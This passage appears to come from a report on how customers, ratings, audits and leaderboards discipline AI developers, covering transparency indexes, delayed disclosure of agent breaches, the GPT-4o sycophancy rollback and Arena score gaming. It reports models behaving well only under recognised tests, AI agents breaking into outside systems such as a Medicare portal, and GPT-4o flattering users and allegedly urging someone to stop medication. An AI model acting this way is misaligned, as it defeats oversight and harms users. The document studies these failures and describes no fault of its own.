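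All of this evidence is weaker if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 test tasks, evaluators would see about 2 failures instead of 20. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. Monitoring real use might, but the developer usually holds the records of that use.

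### Two ratings of companies

Few customers have time to read system cards, so ratings that summarize them could be useful. Wan and colleagues' transparency index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to a model's effects after release. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

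Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the fall in AI companies' transparency from 58 to 40 points, because the criteria changed between editions and the researchers added companies they had not scored before. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it had used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

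The index measures openness rather than safety. Nine indicators concern computing power, including its environmental impact, and only five concern the model's risks. IBM's high score therefore doesn't show that its model is less likely than Claude to harm anyone. The results also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its scores on models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released newer ones.

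According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. This fits the view that business customers discipline developers better than consumers do, since businesses may demand this information before they sign a contract. But three of the four, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not among the leading frontier developers, so the gap may have other causes. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry.

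The AI Safety Index comes closer to what a safety-conscious buyer wants to know. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades, and the table shows three of them.

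| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
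| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Current harms" includes results on safety benchmarks, privacy, major incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. A buyer can't infer a developer's performance on one from its performance on the other. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, but all three failed on existential safety.

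The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct. Yet the grades it gives companies depend heavily on what they choose to publish. It sent them a survey to fill the gaps, but four of the nine companies did not answer. It can't verify the companies' claims, and it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It also couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

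Some of the index's choices are also open to dispute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Some buyers would see that as a political position, not a safety practice. The individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

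### How long bad news takes

Customers can also learn about a developer's failures from the press. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while an OECD project has recently counted more than 300 a month. The two projects evidently count different things. Neither total accounts for how much people use each model, so a popular developer could look worse than a careless one with fewer users.

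Several incidents in 2026 show how long customers can wait for such news.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: later in July | Less than three weeks |
| Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
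| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | 97 days |
| A Google test led to a breach | May | September | Three to five months |

News of the Hugging Face attack came out fastest, and Fortune reported in August that the victim had disclosed it. Google confirmed its breach only after a press report. These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can't include undisclosed incidents.

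Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages. OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual public safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

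OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, and the government announced the breach 14 days after that. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review that began after the July attacks. Services Australia started investigating only after the email arrived. If the Hugging Face attack had not happened, the public might never have learned about the breach.

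OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Part of the remaining delay came from the government, where an official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The agency had taken the portal offline nine days before the announcement, which weakens the case for staying silent to protect a victim while a security hole is open.

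As in Shapiro's model, delay weakens discipline even if customers always learn the truth eventually. If they find out after three months instead of one, the threat of losing them can deter only monthly gains up to about a third as large.

Delayed disclosure also makes ratings less useful. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the first Anthropic breaches and the Google breach had happened but were not yet public. The experts therefore graded both companies without knowing about the breaches.

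### Whether audits and reporting rules would help

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher notes that the companies still write the frameworks and check their own compliance. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. When she wrote, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly near $20 billion, so the maximum fine equalled less than half an hour of revenue.

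Rules on reporting incidents could help customers learn about them sooner. In September, OpenAI said it would publicly report incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. That is much faster than its handling of the Medicare breach, but OpenAI presumably decides when an incident is ready. A law could set a deadline that runs from when the company first detects a breach. Customers still wouldn't see the reports if they went only to the government and stayed confidential.

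Audits could uncover problems that a developer has missed or kept quiet. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. These could catch incidents like those of 2026, though news of them might arrive even later than it did that year. An audit's value to customers also depends on how much of the auditor's findings they can read. California's registry of auditors could help buyers check who did an audit, but not how thorough it was.

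An audit is also only as useful as the standard it checks against. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. She expects Anthropic would pass an audit against this framework, because the company designed it to be easy to meet. She points instead to financial auditing in the US, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's looser approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either.

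Auditors have their own incentives, especially if the audited company chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor has five clients that pay equal fees. It would lose one client if it wrote a strict report, and all five if it wrote a lenient one and someone exposed the leniency. Leniency is therefore more profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five. With 50 clients, that chance would have to be below one in 50. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them would be closer to the five-client case.

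Job prospects, as well as fees, may tie evaluators to AI companies, since the companies want to hire people who know enough to judge them. One of Wan's co-authors took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said that the scores were final by then and that a colleague had independently reviewed his contributions. If a regulator assigned auditors and set their fees, an auditor would no longer lose a client for writing a strict report, but its staff might still hope to work for the developer.

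## The GPT-4o rollback and the protests over its retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users noticed without an auditor's help that the updated model flattered them excessively, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model that August, users complained again, and the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI explained some of its decisions publicly and employees described others to reporters, so both episodes show how a developer weighs what users like against other evidence about a model.

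### Training on what users choose

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's answers during training with several *reward signals*, which cover whether the answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. How much a model flatters people therefore depends partly on how much weight OpenAI gives to users' approval.

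That weight was large for GPT-4o. A Wall Street Journal investigation, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), traced the model's flattery to an internal shift towards user feedback. According to a longer text of the investigation, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices and called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

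People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning. But users loved them, and one person described the effect on daily use as a "'wow' bump". Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was so popular.

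OpenAI also tracked whether people came back. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, helped introduce this kind of measurement in early 2023, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

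A company that tracks whether its customers return is doing roughly what it should under the argument from repeat business. But by this measure, a customer who returns because the advice was good counts the same as one who returns because they can't stop.

### The April 2025 update

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. OpenAI narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

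HH included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and thought it felt off. OpenAI and the Times differ on how clearly the staff identified the problem. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version.

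If OpenAI's account is right, the company overlooked a vague warning, but if the employees are right, it came closer to pandering, because it released the model after staff had recognised the flattery. Even then, whoever approved the release may have thought the team was exaggerating. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the question before launch, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

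OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the GPT-4o update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when its other tests and the A/B results looked good. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, telling the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

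Users may have liked HH in the trial and hated it in public because an average can hide a strong reaction from a few people. Suppose that one user in a thousand finds a new version intolerable and the rest slightly prefer it. A trial with 10,000 people would include about ten of the unhappy users, and the average would still favour the new version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the rollback, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. One in a thousand of those would be 500,000 people, enough to fill social media with screenshots. The Times described the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users", which fits this explanation. Some people may also have changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT call other users geniuses.

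None of these accounts reports that many customers cancelled. With a fault this obvious, public complaints and the damage to OpenAI's reputation seem to have prompted it to respond before cancellations could have cost it much revenue.

### What the rollback left in place

The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

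Keeping GG may have made commercial sense, because users could see that their code worked and had mostly tolerated the milder flattery. But some conversations with ChatGPT should already have worried the company. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI didn't know how common disturbing conversations were, partly because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

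Users in this state can look like satisfied customers. Some in the Times' investigation came back daily and talked to ChatGPT for hours, so they would have counted as successes by any measure of return visits. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more, but in either case more use didn't mean that ChatGPT was doing people more good.

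After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' judgment, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small ones. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results looked good. A company that keeps this promise will sometimes withhold a model that users prefer. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company is keeping it, because they rarely learn about blocked launches.

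In its first post, OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if people grew tired of flattery, and participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment didn't.

### The return of GPT-4o in August

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Stanford psychiatrists, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many customers had not asked for this change, which made OpenAI's most widely used product safer for vulnerable people.

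Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts how complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. By Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman had promised to bring the model back. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for work had been a mistake.

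OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so free users had to stay with GPT-5. This was understandable, since the company had just upset its subscribers. But it let customers pay for a model that OpenAI had replaced with a safer one.

Users had reasons besides flattery for defending GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the menu for choosing a model at the same time, and some people suspected that it was quietly sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others had built working routines around GPT-4o. Altman also raised paying users' limits on GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode, which would not have helped someone who missed the old model's warmth.

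### What the protesters said

Many protesters posted under the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. She and a second researcher read every post and marked which of ten kinds of complaint or attachment it expressed.

About 13 percent of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One user, for example, relied on it as a partner in a creative business. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment, and 6 percent expressed both. Some people had named the chatbot and believed that its personality could not survive in another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote. Most posts, 59 percent, fitted none of the ten categories, so we can learn little from them about why those users objected.

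Lai also found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Among posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6 percent, but that is only 16 of 31 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Posts that mentioned losing the choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. Part of the anger may therefore have been about how OpenAI removed the model, and a few months' notice could have reduced it.

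The study can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed with the protesters. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Someone who was glad to see GPT-4o go, or hadn't noticed the change, had little reason to use a hashtag calling for its return. Lai also covered only one platform, one language and nine days, and she notes that people may exaggerate their feelings when they post for an audience.

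Her evidence is more useful for understanding why people complained instead of leaving. Using Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, Lai notes that few posts described moving to another service. A ChatGPT subscriber could cancel and sign up with Google or Anthropic, but neither sold GPT-4o. Someone who believed that "Rui" existed only in that model could not take him to a competitor, so their best hope was to persuade OpenAI.

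### Pressure to win users back

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, despite OpenAI's concern about flattery. He told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

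OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" that spring, in response to sycophancy. It said that changes in October had reduced the share of GPT-5's answers that did not fully follow its mental health guidelines by 65 percent. But around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. ChatGPT users could choose personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky".

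In early December, Altman went further and declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on a public leaderboard and Anthropic had moved slightly ahead among corporate clients. Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Seven months earlier, the company had blamed user feedback for helping to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

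The memo doesn't show that OpenAI repeated its mistake. User feedback can reveal real faults, such as slow answers and pointless refusals. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Still, pressure from competitors pushed OpenAI back towards the kind of evidence that had misled it. In the longer text reposted by Low, the Journal adds that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it.

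If the safer model was less attractive to users in general, as the October message suggests, the protesters may have been the visible part of a much larger group who missed the old ChatGPT. But Google had released a popular image generator in August, so OpenAI could have been losing ground for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI would need A/B tests that varied only the tone to separate these explanations.

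### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who missed it had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now adjust the newer models' warmth and enthusiasm.

The 0.1 percent figure needs some context:

- It can still mean a lot of people. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) calculated that 0.1 percent of 800 million users is 800,000. The true number could be lower, since 800 million was a count of weekly users and OpenAI's figure was daily.
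- OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, but its figure appears to cover all users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of everyone would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o.
- Subscribers had to select GPT-4o themselves, so people who liked both models may have just used the default.
- A daily figure also misses some people who used the model once or twice a week, and it doesn't show how much those who did use it would mind losing it.

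Even with these adjustments, most paying customers were probably using another model. Opponents organised a petition that had more than 21,000 signatures by mid-February, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026). That would be about 2.6 percent of Clubic's 800,000. In China, where people need software to get around the block on ChatGPT, fans threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* (2026).

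This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. If all 800,000 people had been paying $20 a month and had left, the company would have lost about $190 million a year in revenue. It presumably expected most of them to stay, or thought that keeping the model would cost more. It had also given two weeks' notice and offered a friendlier replacement, which met some of the complaints from August.

The campaign continued after the retirement, and in October 2026 supporters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) quotes one supporter's complaint that OpenAI considers the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. OpenAI still let developers use some versions of GPT-4o in their own software, but planned to withdraw the oldest on 23 October.

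Publishing the weights would give the protesters a form of exit, because they could keep using the model whatever OpenAI decided. But no one could then withdraw the model if it harmed people, and a user in a crisis would be less likely to benefit from safeguards that OpenAI later added to ChatGPT.

### The lawsuits

Some users were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o while others were suing over it. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, said ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. By June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

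Several plaintiffs blame competition. They allege that Altman learned of a Google launch planned for 14 May 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If true, this would be an example of the race for speed harming users as well as outsiders. Other plaintiffs allege that the model's design encouraged dependence. OpenAI disputes how much its chatbot contributed in such cases.

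In October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that win users' trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. They want courts to order changes to the product and make OpenAI give up profits from young users who were harmed. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them.

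Another lawsuit illustrates the possible harm of keeping GPT-4o available. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, 31, allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and eventually stop her epilepsy medicine and to hide this from her doctors. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model, and her parents sued in October. If their account is correct, she was relying on a model that OpenAI had tried to replace six months earlier.

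OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It gave a similar answer to the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after allegedly following GPT-4o's advice about combining drugs. They sued a year later, as CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already withdrawn the model by the time the public could read either complaint, so customers could no longer stop using it in response, only decide whether the allegations made them trust its successors less.

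Lawsuits can still make OpenAI more careful where the threat of losing customers doesn't. A company may lose very little revenue when one user dies, but it can owe that user's family large damages. Courts can also force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show whether its staff knew about the model's flattery before the April launch.

### Whose judgment OpenAI followed

The April rollback is good evidence that users can correct a developer quickly when a fault is obvious and embarrassing. OpenAI began withdrawing the model three days after completing its rollout. But users' complaints led it to remove only the most extreme flattery. A developer that learned nothing else from the episode might just make its next model's flattery less noticeable.

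The evidence that users' approval helped cause the problem is also strong, because it comes from both OpenAI itself and its employees. OpenAI was cautious about how much the thumbs-up signal alone contributed, because the update combined several changes. According to the Times, its internal teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

These conclusions are compatible because the same public can reward flattery in private and condemn it when somebody posts a ridiculous example. A person who gives a thumbs-up to a kind answer is judging that answer, and may never have wanted OpenAI to train the next model to be equally kind about bad ideas. OpenAI chose to use those ratings as a training target and to trust the A/B results over its testers. Anthropic's sycophancy test suggests that developers could still look for the problem despite competition.

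It is harder to say whether a small group imposed its wishes on everyone else in August. The protesters in Lai's study were few, and by January most users had switched to other models. But everyone else could still use GPT-5 after GPT-4o returned as a paid option, so most people had no reason to oppose its return. The protesters may have affected other users more through the later default models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI said that their feedback "directly shaped" these models' personalities, though it also made warmth adjustable. Other users might have liked that warmth too, as the October message implies.

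We also cannot assume that the protesters were mistaken about their own interests. Some said that GPT-4o had comforted them when nobody else did, and losing that could be a real harm. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that Altman called it "heartbreaking" that some users said they had never had anyone support them before. But OpenAI could not tell from the protesters' gratitude or subscriptions which of them the model was helping and which it was making worse.

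OpenAI did start looking for that information itself. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause their symptoms, since some people in any user base that large will be ill. But the company could now check how its models responded to such users, which neither its A/B tests nor public complaints were meant to measure.

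The August launch is the best evidence that OpenAI did not always pander. The company knew how much users liked the old model, but it released a less flattering one before Raine's parents filed their lawsuit later that month. Press reports about delusional users had probably added to the pressure, and some employees had personal reasons to care. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues in June about the work to protect vulnerable users, several told him stories about their friends and relatives.

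## Public preference leaderboards and what they reward

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers. On the website Arena, people make the same kind of choice, and their votes produce a public ranking of models, called a *preference leaderboard*. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, since renamed Arena.

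Most customers can't compare dozens of models themselves, so a ranking based on millions of votes could help them notice when a better product is available. But the ranking also gives developers a reason to please Arena's voters, who may not want the same things as customers.

### From votes to scores

An Arena user types a request, reads answers from two models, and either votes for one or declares a tie. Contrary Research explains that the site hides the models' names, so voters can judge only by the answers.

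If Arena just counted wins, a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model* instead, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank athletes and video-game players. Each AI model gets a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena looks for the scores that best fit all the votes. On 22 November 2026, when its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, Arena (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon, in second place, 1,520. Their scores convert into a win rate as follows:

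1. The difference, 1,520 − 1,527, is −7, and dividing it by 400 gives −0.0175.
2. Ten to the power of −0.0175 is about 0.96.
3. The chance that Carbon wins is 1/1.96, or about 51 percent.

Leaving ties aside, voters would therefore prefer the top model to the runner-up only 51 times in 100. They would prefer it to the tenth-place model, which scored 1,501, about 54 times in 100. A 100-point lead would mean 64 wins in 100.

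The formula can compare models that have never been matched directly, because it assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This assumption can fail when models have different strengths, such as poetry and code.

Small differences in rank can have large consequences. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. A new leader makes an easy headline for journalists, and buyers can use the top of the list as a shortlist. Losing the lead on a public leaderboard also helped prompt OpenAI's "code red".

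### Publishing the best of many scores

The most detailed criticism of the ranking comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, who examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and no academic lab tested any.

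A developer can gain from this even if all the versions are identical. Suppose it submits ten copies of one model and each gets 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts. With so few votes, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 11 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 17 points too high. An extra 17 points raises a win rate only from 50 to 52 percent, but in the November 2026 ranking it would have moved the model in tenth place up to third.

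Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such a gap is within the normal margin of error. That's correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can benefit from that error by publishing the higher one.

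The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the versions differed in quality. In their summary of findings, they report that choosing the best of ten adds about 100 points, but in their main text they report that choosing the best of 20 adds about 50. These can't both describe the same simulation, because more attempts can't lower the expected maximum. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, the reasoning in the example above gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only advantage.

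Luck also wears off as new votes come in after release. LMArena argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. A developer that tests 27 versions can learn which tone or format wins the most votes, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

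Developers whose models appear often on Arena also collect more data from its users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks.

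LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of voters. Singh and colleagues noted that its results correlate closely with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold once somebody trains a model for one of the rankings. The company itself provided better evidence in October 2026, when it reported that it had trained an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million Arena votes and explicit quality criteria, and that the model had risen to second place in the live image ranking (Arena, 2026). So training on Arena's votes probably helps a model win them, at least for images, though the quality criteria may explain part of the gain.

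Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. LMArena replied that any provider could test unreleased models under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had tested none before then and ran these tests only to measure the advantage they gave. Even if the policy was open to everyone, it gave the most help to providers that knew about it and had many versions to test.

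### Llama 4 Maverick

A ranked model can differ markedly from the one customers get. In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public version. When they tried the public version, they missed the lively, emoji-filled answers they had seen there.

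LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The voters had no reason to feel cheated, since they preferred the answers they saw, but Meta misled the people who used the ranking to choose a model. Meta may have had good reasons to release a plainer version than the one voters saw, because a company that builds its own software on a model may not want emoji. But in that case, the votes had rewarded something those customers didn't want.

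Arena has since tightened its rules. It can list a model's score before public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ. Since September 2025, it has labelled scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting, which addresses another complaint by Singh and colleagues. They found that 205 models had nearly disappeared from comparisons, while only 47 were officially retired.

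But the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several unreleased versions, withdraw any of them and keep the scores private. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score, with no option to withdraw it.

### What wins a vote

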